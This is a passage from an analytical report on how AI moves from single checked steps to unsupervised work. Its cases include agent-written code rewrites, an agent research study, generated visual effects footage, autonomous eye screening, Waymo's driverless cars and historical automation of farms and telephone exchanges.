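People who check the finished product instead of reading the code will also find the program hard to repair later without AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Fable, the model behind the Bun port, was temporarily unavailable because of US export controls. Sumner says the team can still maintain Bun because the Rust code follows the structure of the Zig code they already knew. A team would not have that familiarity with a program that agents wrote from scratch.

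### Critical code

Bun and the Copilot runtime are infrastructure that other companies' products depend on. Their owners still let agents rewrite them, so high stakes alone have not kept AI to small steps. Both owners put extra safeguards between the merge and the users. Since merging, Bun has been through 11 rounds of AI security review. Its team also runs fuzzing around the clock, feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. By July, the fuzzer had made 100 billion runs, which led to about 15 pull requests. An agent writes each fix, and a person reviews it. GitHub left the fastest way of running its new runtime off by default, so users must opt in.

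Microsoft took more time over .NET, the platform on which a large amount of business software runs. Instead of handing over a rewrite, it tried the Copilot agent for ten months on the platform's core code, which it describes as among the most scrutinised open-source code in the world. OpenAI's stated rule is that people remain "fully accountable for every line that ships", even when agents help with planning, architecture and debugging (Nicholson, 2025, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*). At the speed at which code is written in 2026, engineers can be accountable under this rule for lines they have never seen.

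Arie van Deursen thinks older systems will be much harder to rewrite. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing its C and C++ code by 2030. Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe such a claim.

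The Bun port beat Microsoft's target on speed, with one engineer and a million added lines in 11 days. But it does not answer the objection, because Bun had an exceptional set of tests. Many old systems in banks and ministries have few tests, and some of their rules exist only in the code and in the habits of the people who use it. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about rewrites, concedes that agents miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

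Errors in payment and medical device software are also harder to undo. A bank can restore last week's software in minutes, but it cannot as easily recover money that the faulty version sent to the wrong accounts, and restoring an infusion pump's software does not help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. Elsewhere, long chains of AI steps take little human effort because errors are easy to detect and undo. Errors in payment and device software can still be easy to detect if its owners write thorough tests, run the old and new versions together on copies of real data, and let the new version act only after the two have agreed for some time. People would then spend their effort deciding what counts as agreement instead of reading code.

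### The steps that agents still fail

Writing code is only part of most projects. In AI research, building and running the software takes a lot of the time, but the hard part is deciding what to build. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues separated the engineering from the rest of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so it could not look up the findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the result.

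The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix.

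The original researchers nevertheless clearly rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budgets for the model. They also broke simple instructions, such as the conference's nine-page limit.

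Part of the explanation is that code is easy to check. A crash shows immediately that a program has failed, but a researcher who gives up on a good idea too early gets no such signal. The agents did get feedback on their judgement, though, because other AI systems reviewed the drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its criticisms included many that the human experts later made, along with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the study. Easy feedback was not enough, because the agents could not tell which criticism mattered most or change course in response.

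Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and informed people in the survey had underestimated the agents' engineering. For now, the result fits what happened at Bun and GitHub, where people chose the goal and the approach and agents did most of the rest.

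### How software fares on the three claims

The claim about entry holds. AI came into routine professional use by completing lines that a programmer accepted or rejected one at a time.

The claim about growth holds more clearly in programming than in radiology or translation. AI went from completing a line to planning, writing, running and correcting code, and the amount of work between human checks grew from one suggestion to a pull request. In GitHub's rewrite, the average pull request was more than 6,000 lines. Much of the old checking was still done, but tests, compilers and reviewing agents did part of it, so a firm without good tests cannot safely copy the result.

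Whether any of this work now runs without a person depends on where the workflow ends. AI wrote and reviewed most of the lines in these rewrites, and no person checked those lines individually. But Sumner read parts of the code, tried the program and pressed the merge button, and GitHub's engineers reviewed pull requests, so neither rewrite was automated end to end. People come closer to full automation when they ask a chatbot for a program and run it without being able to read the code. They notice when the program fails outright, but not when it gives a wrong answer without any sign of an error.

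## Has AI in visual effects moved from single tasks to finished shots?

AI entered visual effects through small repetitive steps, and since 2025 Netflix has put footage made with generative AI into finished series. Such footage is still uncommon in professional effects work, partly because artists find it hard to correct. Programmers could let AI agents work for days because automatic tests caught many of the agents' mistakes. Effects artists have no such tests, but they can judge a five-second shot by watching it, and a studio loses only time and money on a bad one.

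### How artists build an effects shot

Suppose an actor jumps between two rooftops on a wire, and the director wants a burning city in the background. An effects house divides the work. One artist reconstructs the camera's movement so that the digital city shifts in perspective as the real rooftops do. Another traces the actor's outline frame by frame (rotoscoping) to separate the actor from the original background. A third paints out the wire. Others model, animate and light the city, and a computer renders it as images. A compositor then combines the layers, and the supervisor and director send back notes until they approve the shot.

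Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, so five seconds contain 120 frames, and a wrong outline in a few of them causes flicker. Software now helps with four of the most repetitive steps.

| Step | What the software does | How an artist checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching camera movement | Follows fixed points in the footage and calculates the camera's path | Puts a simple digital object in the scene and watches whether it slides |
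| Rotoscoping | Carries an outline from one frame to the next | Plays the cut-out over a bright background and looks for flickering edges |
| Removing wires | Fills the gap using nearby pixels or other frames | Looks for smears, frame by frame |
| De-noising | Predicts a clean image from a grainy render | Compares fine detail, such as hair, with a slower render |

Camera matching relied on geometry long before machine learning became useful. The other tools came as features of programs that artists already used. Adobe added Roto Brush to After Effects in 2010 and rebuilt it with machine learning ten years later. In 2021 Foundry added CopyCat to Nuke, its compositing program. An artist finishes an effect on a few frames, and CopyCat trains a small neural network on the before-and-after pairs and applies it to the rest. If a frame comes out wrong, the artist corrects it, adds it to the examples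 and trains the network again.

AI's effect on daily work is unclear. Roland Berger's *AI in VFX* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, finds that AI reduces the time and labour for structured, repeatable tasks. In *why AI orchestration is vital for VFX studios using open-source models* (2026), Adam Cherbetji, who directs AI research products at Foundry, argues that this frees artists for more sophisticated work, though Foundry sells such tools. Artists' own accounts differ. *The limits of disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews with 12 artists and 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. A senior artist said AI could get "about 75 percent of the way there" with rotoscoping, while two junior artists said they were still doing it by hand. Twelve people cannot represent a global industry, but the two accounts are compatible, because the unfinished quarter could take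 up most of the time if it consists of hair and motion blur.

### Why a whole shot is hard to generate

A generative video model produces the city, the lighting and the movement at once, and a person can check the result quickly. Under the chaining model, generating whole shots would therefore be the better choice even if most attempts failed.

Generated shots that are nearly right are hard to fix. In ordinary effects work each element has its own layer, so an artist can darken the sky without touching the actor, but a generated shot has no separate layers. One artist told Narayan and colleagues that if the sky looks good but the middle distance is wrong, "you have to regenerate everything and hope it behaves". Others described characters that changed between shots, lighting that didn't match and edges that jittered.

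If a shot must meet ten separate requirements and the model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, about one attempt in nine will meet all ten. With 20 requirements, about one in 87 will meet them all. An artist working in layers would fix the few that failed and keep the rest. Generated footage should therefore work much better for a distant crowd or a city skyline, where the director has few exact demands, than for a close-up of a character the audience knows.

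Studios also use generated images that never reach the screen, which avoids most of the problem. Directors use them as moving mood boards or to try out a scene before filming it. One studio owner said AI-made designs had won a client's initial approval, but artists then had to rebuild everything in their usual software. In that case AI sped up the decision but added work afterwards.

### What has reached the screen

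The clearest early case of generated footage in a major series is Netflix's Argentine science-fiction drama *El Eternauta*, released in April 2025. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the company completed a building-collapse sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional methods. According to The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene*, the scene also used virtual production tools, so generation may not account for all of the gain. The sequence was a small part of the series' effects work. One effects house, CONTROL, delivered around 200 shots, according to Creative Bloq.

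In July 2026 Netflix reported much wider use, saying that productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in six months, mostly in post-production (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). It named three, the Indian series *Glory*, the Brazilian *Brasil 70* and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*, and said the tools had produced larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots. Sarandos said *The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", made twice as fast and at half the cost of other methods.

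The count of 300 titles is a poor measure of finished shots because it covers everything from early concepts to delivery. A series that used AI for one background counts as much as one that used it throughout. The 17 minutes are more informative. At five seconds a shot, they would come to about 200 shots, roughly as many as CONTROL made for *El Eternauta*. But "AI-enhanced" could mean a fully generated battle or a filmed one with extra soldiers added.

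The savings are also uncertain. The reported gain in speed fell from tenfold on one sequence to twofold on 17 minutes, as one would expect if Netflix chose the first example to impress. Netflix also told shareholders, in a letter quoted by IBC, that some productions would have left out key shots without AI. Making such a shot with AI at half the usual price adds to the budget and takes no work from artists. Fortune (2026) reports that Netflix will probably reinvest the savings. All of these numbers come from Netflix, which has an interest in telling investors that its spending goes further.

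Animation may offer a more radical test. Lang reports that Netflix has been hiring for INKubator, which job advertisements called a "GenAI-native" studio for shorts and specials. Netflix later described it as an artist-led incubator and said its main animation studios would keep their traditional methods. If INKubator builds its production around generative models from the start, AI will have entered that workflow at several steps at once.

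### Why effects houses lost work

Employment in American film and video production fell by more than a third, from 289,100 in October 2022 to a provisional 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The figures cover all production work, not only effects, and exclude effects houses in Canada, Britain and India.

Generated footage is unlikely to be the main cause, because about nine tenths of the loss came before *El Eternauta* was released in April 2025. Employment had fallen to 194,200 by then. The writers' and actors' strikes explain part of the fall. Employment dropped from 251,800 in April 2023 to 204,100 that October, then recovered to 232,800 by February 2024. It fell by another 36,000 over the next 11 months, with no strike holding up filming.

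Effects houses mostly describe a shortage of work. In Post Magazine's *Outlook*, the European studio PFX says streaming companies no longer need to entertain millions of people stuck at home, and producers remain cautious after the strikes. Subsidies matter too. The Logic reports that in May 2024 Quebec raised its tax credit for effects work to 25% but limited it to 65% of expenses, so the credit on a large contract comes to about 16% of the total. The effects company DNEG made major cuts in Montreal that August as work slowed. Framestore closed its Vancouver studio the same year, blaming an industry-wide drop in production.

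Technicolor, which owned several well-known effects houses, collapsed in early 2025. Pennington, writing for the trade body IBC, links the collapse to AI, which he expects to undermine most effects jobs. He also says the industry has long been notorious for tiny profit margins and last-minute demands from clients. Under those conditions, a company can fail after losing a few contracts, even without AI.

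AI may still have eliminated some jobs. A studio that expects to automate rotoscoping may hire fewer juniors before the software is ready, and we could not tell from the production figures whether jobs were lost for that reason or for lack of commissions. One executive quoted by Narayan and colleagues expects fewer artists on each project but more projects. Fewer artists per project would fit what Netflix says about speed, but the increase in projects has yet to happen, as employment is near its lowest level in a decade, excluding the pandemic.

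### Consent, copyright and contracts

Actors have the strongest protection. Members of their American union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a contract with the studios in 2026 with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. It runs until June 2030. The union's rules already required consent, and in most cases further payment, before a studio reused a digital replica, an AI copy of a real performer (SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024)). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out several additions:

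- The protections apply even if a studio builds the replica from the film's own footage, without scanning the actor.
- A studio can alter a performance without new consent only within the script that the actor had by the last day of filming the scene.
- For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio needs consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- A studio that sells performances to an outside company to train a public AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the terms.

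The new contract also restricts "synthetics", generated characters that look like real people but copy no identifiable performer. Producers say they do not intend to cast a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they must show that a digital replica could not do the same. They must also notify the union and bargain. If bargaining fails, the union can seek damages larger than an actor's fee. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value" and that the union expects each case to take about a month. That delay may deter a producer with a shooting schedule more than the wording does. The studios had rejected a fixed payment for each synthetic, saying such performers were still hypothetical.

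Crew members have weaker protection. According to Duke University, their union, IATSE, published principles in 2023 that accept AI as a tool as long as members do not lose jobs. Its 2024 contract bars employers from making anyone write AI prompts that would displace a covered worker. But most effects artists do not belong to a union, so the people who do the rotoscoping have the least say over its automation.

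Studios add their own rules, mainly to protect their copyright. Netflix partners must disclose any planned use of generative AI, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. They need written approval if the output will appear in the finished programme or involves an actor's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. Cartoon Brew explains that mood boards and incidental background posters usually need little oversight. Netflix also tells partners to avoid tools that store production material or train on it. An effects studio owner told Narayan and colleagues about a similar "hard rule" against putting any client's material into public models. Artists may therefore have to wait for a private version of a new video model before they can use it on a film.

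These rules haven't stopped adoption, given Netflix's 300 titles, but they may affect which uses studios choose. Netflix names crowds, battles and landscapes, which rarely need a leading actor's consent. These shots also have the fewest exact requirements, so the technology's limits would produce the same pattern. If studios still avoid generated faces once models can keep a face consistent across a whole film, contracts will be the likelier reason.

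Bad frames can be harder to spot in documentaries than in other productions. A generated battle can look perfect and still show the wrong uniforms or an event that never happened, and an effects supervisor may not notice. Netflix warns against content that viewers could mistake for real events, but detecting such content takes a historian as well as an artist.

### Small steps, then a separate leap

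AI entered professional visual effects one subtask at a time, inside familiar programs, and artists checked each result. Since little danger was involved, the limits of the technology and the convenience of adding a tool to existing software must be enough to lead to this kind of entry.

The claim about growth is only partly true. A generated shot does combine several steps under one check, but it comes from a different kind of model that skips rotoscoping and lighting, not from expanding or joining the earlier tools. This kind of model now competes with the old process on some shots, while the rest are still made in separate steps.

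The claim about unsupervised work has not held so far in film and television. Software cleans up frames that no one inspects individually, but a supervisor or director still approves the shot. Low stakes have not removed that last check, because a shot has no correct answer that a program could test for and is finished only when the director accepts it.

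## Which AI systems worked without a human from the start?

In parts of medicine and transport, where errors injure people, a few AI systems now work without a person approving what they do. Visual effects studios still have a person approve every shot, although a bad shot injures nobody. Some of the medical and transport systems have worked without approval since they entered service, while others did a whole job from the start but had a person supervising at first. Both groups are the best evidence against the claim that AI enters a field one checked step at a time.

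### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and treatment works best when it starts early. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

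IDx-DR moves the test to the primary care clinic, where these patients already go. A staff member photographs both eyes. The software checks that the photographs are good enough to read, then reports whether it has found more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, but no clinician looks at the images first.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider images and a scan that shows swelling in the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images. Of the 819 people with results from both the software and the centre, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity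 (the share of people with more than mild disease it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without it that the software cleared) was 90.7%.

Both figures beat the targets set with the FDA, which were 85% and 82.5%. But the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the 85% target. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. Still, the software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

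Most of the benefit comes from testing people who would otherwise go untested. Suppose 1,000 people like those in the trial include about 240 with the disease. If half of the 1,000 see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, the examinations find about 88. If all of them have the test at a clinic visit, and the software gives a result for 96% and detects 87% of cases, it finds about 200. The patients it flags must then see a specialist, and the trial did not measure whether they did. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial that supports the claim that more people get tested, in which an autonomous eye test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

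The software gave no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would miss those 10. IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. It gave a clear result to six people with a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, which an eye specialist might have noticed. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma.

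The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That is a small part of American primary care, and the number doesn't show how many patients take the test. Unusually, the manufacturer accepts liability for the readings. It has since adapted the software to a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a 2023 test of this version at eight primary care sites. Competitors have followed, including AEYE-DS, which was tested in over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). Eight years after the first authorisation, these systems are used in more places but still do the same reading.

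The chaining model helps explain why there was no supervised stage. In the model, a single AI step never saves time if checking it takes as long as doing the step by hand, and someone checking a retinal reading has to look at the same images, which is most of the work. A primary care clinic also has nobody qualified to do the checking, which is largely why it needs the software.

### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

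Driving is an extreme case of the same problem, because watching a car drive takes as long as driving it. A taxi company that paid someone to supervise each car would save nothing. A private owner would gain some comfort, but only by watching the road less closely, which defeats the purpose of supervising.

Around 2013, Google's car project, which became Waymo in 2016, let employees use a car that drove itself on the freeway, provided they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017. Drivers who have lost track of the traffic need time to understand the situation, which an emergency doesn't give them, so Google dropped the feature and worked only on cars that need no driver. Waymo still had trained safety drivers at the wheel when it began carrying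 members of the public in 2017, and it opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

Most carmakers instead widened driver assistance gradually. Tesla, the best-known example, has sold such features for about a decade and extended them from highways to city streets, while the owner remains responsible for watching. This approach has advantages, since customers pay for the cars and take them onto every kind of road. But according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Tesla's own taxi service operated only in Austin in early 2026, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a human safety monitor.

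Waymo's service is far larger, operating in 15 American metropolitan areas and providing over half a million trips a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, it reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury (about three instead of 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

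The company made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. The gap is too large for chance or modest differences in reporting to explain. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, because the U.S. has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Even at the human rate, there would be only about three deaths in 271 million miles. The cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026), and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

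### The people behind a driverless car

A Waymo car in a confusing situation can request help from a remote agent. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. At 400,000 rides a week, it comes to less than two minutes of agent time per ride.

Waymo's remote assistance agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The company says they advise the car but cannot steer it, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Aurora describes a similar arrangement in a letter published by Senator Markey's office: its driverless trucks send a request in certain situations, and a specialist supplies context.

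A ride on which a human agent answers a question is not end-to-end by a strict definition, because a person did part of a step. But the agent sees only the cases the software refers, so this is closer to case selection than to checking. The agent can also introduce errors. Companies told Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that. If the doubt is justified, the software is a weaker check on the agent than the companies claim.

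### When stopping is not safe

Waymo began with city streets and opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. A car that is unsure on a city street can usually slow down or stop without much danger, but stopping on a freeway can cause a crash.

Waymo stopped its freeway service twice in 2026. It paused the service in May after cars drove into construction zones, then recalled its software and resumed in July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame where people were working, though nobody was hurt. The next day a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard",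 and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over how they handled closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the earlier recall. The software sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. The second cause undermines the idea of handing difficult cases to people, because a car won't request help in a situation it has classified as ordinary. Breast-screening software that clears images alone has the same weakness.

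California's order is also a rare example of a regulator withdrawing permission for unsupervised AI. It counts against the claim that some cases end up with no person involved, but only for freeways. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways outside California with trained drivers at the wheel.

Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot pull over. Passenger aviation has closely followed the first two parts of the common account, with automation taking over one piece of flying after another, including some landings in poor visibility. Two pilots remain in the cockpit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI’s Uneven Progress* attributes this to passengers' expectations, cautious regulation and the need for judgement in emergencies. According to the article, the European Union's aviation safety agency doesn't expect full autonomy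 in commercial flight until after 2050.

According to the article, cargo and military flights will probably get there much sooner, since they carry no passengers and face lighter rules. Reliable Robotics, a company developing autonomous aircraft, plans to begin in those markets. These flights could still endanger people on the ground, so much will depend on where they go. Flying cargo only over open country would limit the system to a narrow set of cases chosen for safety, much as Waymo limits its cars to mapped streets.

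### AI that treats or advises the public directly

Several newer services deal with patients or clients without a professional in between, although those described as "autonomous" work in quite different ways. Flok Health runs an AI physiotherapist for back pain, which the National Health Service lets work unsupervised, according to The Next Web. Back pain suits such a service because most of it improves with exercise and advice, and the few dangerous causes have known warning signs that software can ask about before sending the patient to a clinician.

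In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The trial excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, and doubtful cases go to a doctor. Under the announced plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so the trial begins with a short supervised stage. Renewing a prescription is easier than writing the first one, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

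The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law in 2025 as England's first AI-driven law firm, but the firm is less autonomous than that suggests. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software is not allowed to propose case law, named solicitors remain responsible, and the client has to approve each step. But the client may have less legal knowledge than the software, and may approve a flawed claim because the letter looks professional. Garfield fits the claim about entry only if approval by someone who can't judge the work counts as a check.

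### A higher score and no patients

Some of the most capable medical AI is not used to treat patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system, which works through a simulated case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and doctors without them 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

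Microsoft's study compared its system with individual doctors, whereas a hospital would refer many of the difficult cases to specialists. Every simulated case also had an expected diagnosis. In the IDx-DR trial, about three quarters of the participants did not have the disease, so the trial could measure how often the software wrongly flagged people without it. A system that searches for rare diseases could do a lot of harm in a clinic by prompting unnecessary tests, even if it was excellent at diagnosing patients who have one. Microsoft's study recorded the estimated cost of tests, which is some protection against this, but it could not show what happened to patients afterwards.

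Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with no start date yet. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors reach independently. If MAI-DxO later enters routine care in this form, it will take over several steps at once, from taking the history to making the diagnosis. That would count against the claim that AI enters high-stakes industries one subtask at a time, even if a doctor approved the result.

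IDx-DR, which detects a single disease with 87% sensitivity, has been allowed to work alone since 2018. A system that outscores doctors by 47 percentage points on hard cases, however, has yet to begin a hospital study. Evidently, the score doesn't decide which systems may work alone. A regulator can state exactly what IDx-DR is for, test it on the kind of people who will use it, and specify what happens when it gives no result. Nobody has yet done this for general diagnosis, where the range of possible patients and errors is very large.

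### How far the exceptions go

The systems that now serve the public have some things in common, but not everything that their supporters tend to mention.

| System | Cases it accepts | What goes to people |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Positive results and unreadable photographs |
| Waymo | Trips on mapped roads in its service areas | Confusing situations, crashes and other incidents |
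| Utah's trial | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Doubtful renewals |
| Garfield.Law | Debts of up to £10,000 | Approval of every step, by the client |

All four systems take a narrow range of cases and have a point at which a person gets involved. Unmet demand makes it easier for AI to start without supervision, but it isn't necessary. Eye screening clearly has unmet demand, and small debts probably do too, since they are seldom worth a solicitor's fee. In those fields the alternative to the AI is often no service, so the system can be useful without matching a professional, and it displaces few of them. But Waymo entered cities that already had plenty of taxis and Uber drivers, and Inquisitr cites a report that Waymo's rides cost more on average than theirs.

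The work needed to check the AI may matter more. In both eye screening and taxis, a checker would have to repeat nearly the whole job, so supervised use had little commercial value. This cannot be the full explanation, because checking a mammogram takes just as much work and AI still entered breast screening as an aid to readers. But breast screening services already employed those readers and wanted to find more cancers, whereas a primary care clinic has no retina specialist for AI to assist.

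IDx-DR refutes the claim about entry for diabetic eye screening in American primary care. Its trial shouldn't count as a supervised stage, because nearly every system has a test period, and counting those would make the claim impossible to contradict in any field. Waymo is a weaker counterexample, because safety drivers supervised its first paid rides. It still doesn't fit the claim for taxis, since the software took over all of the driving at once. For driving as a whole, the claim holds, because ordinary cars had driver assistance long before anyone could hail a driverless one. As in visual effects, the more complete system did not develop from the assistive one.

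The evidence is weaker for the claim that these systems grow by adding subtasks. IDx-DR has done the same reading since 2018. Waymo's software already did all the driving on the first public rides, when a safety driver could still take over, so removing that driver took away a human check without adding a subtask. The systems instead expanded to more clinics, cities and types of road. Each expansion brought cases that the earlier evidence did not cover. For example, when Waymo's freeway software failed to recognise a construction zone, no driver was on board to notice.

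## Does the same sequence appear beyond these cases?

Radiology, translation, software and visual effects all have well-known AI tools, and IDx-DR and Waymo attracted attention because they were unusual, so evidence collected for other purposes is a fairer test. Economic historians have studied how American farms adopted tractors and how telephone companies replaced their operators, and economists now have data on the tasks people give to AI in hundreds of occupations. Both histories include long delays, for nearly opposite reasons. Early tractors could do too few farm tasks, while the telephone switch did a single task that affected almost everything else in the business.

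### Tractors and the steps they could not do

Ford launched the first commercially successful American tractor, the Fordson, in 1917. It could plough, harrow and pull a grain harvester, but it sat too low to work among growing corn without destroying the crop. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that farmers could use tractors of this type for 77% of field operations for common grains, but only 38% for row crops such as corn.

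A corn farmer who bought a tractor therefore still needed horses. According to the same 1922 study, the work the tractor could not do took four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. The tractor would have replaced two horses at most, and perhaps none. Another writer of the time estimated that only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

Manufacturers knew that farmers lacked a general-purpose tractor, but only one of the leading firms, International Harvester, tried seriously to build one. It began work around 1919. Its executives voted to stop the funding in 1921, but the project survived on money that the company's president set aside. The Farmall went on sale in 1925, with a higher body and adjustable wheel spacing that let it plough, weed between the rows and harvest. Fixed-wheel models made up 96% of the tractors that the four main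 manufacturers built between 1917 and 1928. From 1933 to 1940, more than 85% were general-purpose.

Farmers bought tractors in the same order. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor adoption rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of a county's farmland that grew wheat, so a county with half its land in wheat would have gained about 16 points more than one with a tenth. The amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up. Gross checked whether farm size, credit, New Deal relief or the Dust Bowl could explain this, and the result held.

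Horses and tractors worked side by side for decades. Feeding farm horses and mules took about 79 million acres of crops in 1915, about 63 million in 1930, and only about 5 million by 1960. Farmers already owned the animals and could keep them until they grew old. Horses and feed also probably became cheaper as tractors spread, which made it easier to delay switching to tractors.

The tractor fits the claim about entry, since it began with a few operations on some crops. It fits the claim about growth less well, because the Fordson did not gradually gain the ability to weed corn, and a rival firm had to design a different machine. Generative video had a similar relationship to the older effects tools. The tractor case does not test the claim about unsupervised work, because a farmer drove every tractor.

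The corn farm also had a cost that the chaining model, which counts the minutes each AI step saves, leaves out. A farmer could not keep two thirds of a team of horses. Similarly, a hospital that must have a radiologist on duty all night saves little when AI reads some of the night's scans, until it reads enough for the hospital to change the rota.

### The step that touched everything else

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) studied why this one step took nearly 90 years to automate. AT&T was the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century and made its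 own equipment, so neither a shortage of money nor bargaining trouble with suppliers can explain the delay.

The step was call switching, in which an operator connected two telephones by plugging a wire into a board. The operator who answered the caller also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers or helped callers who could not get through. A switch did none of this other work, so AT&T had to find new ways to do it. It also had to rewire exchanges, issue new handsets and directories, persuade regulators to accept a different cost structure, and teach the public to dial.

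Even telephone numbers were an obstacle. In a large city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but nobody could dial a name on a numeric dial. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

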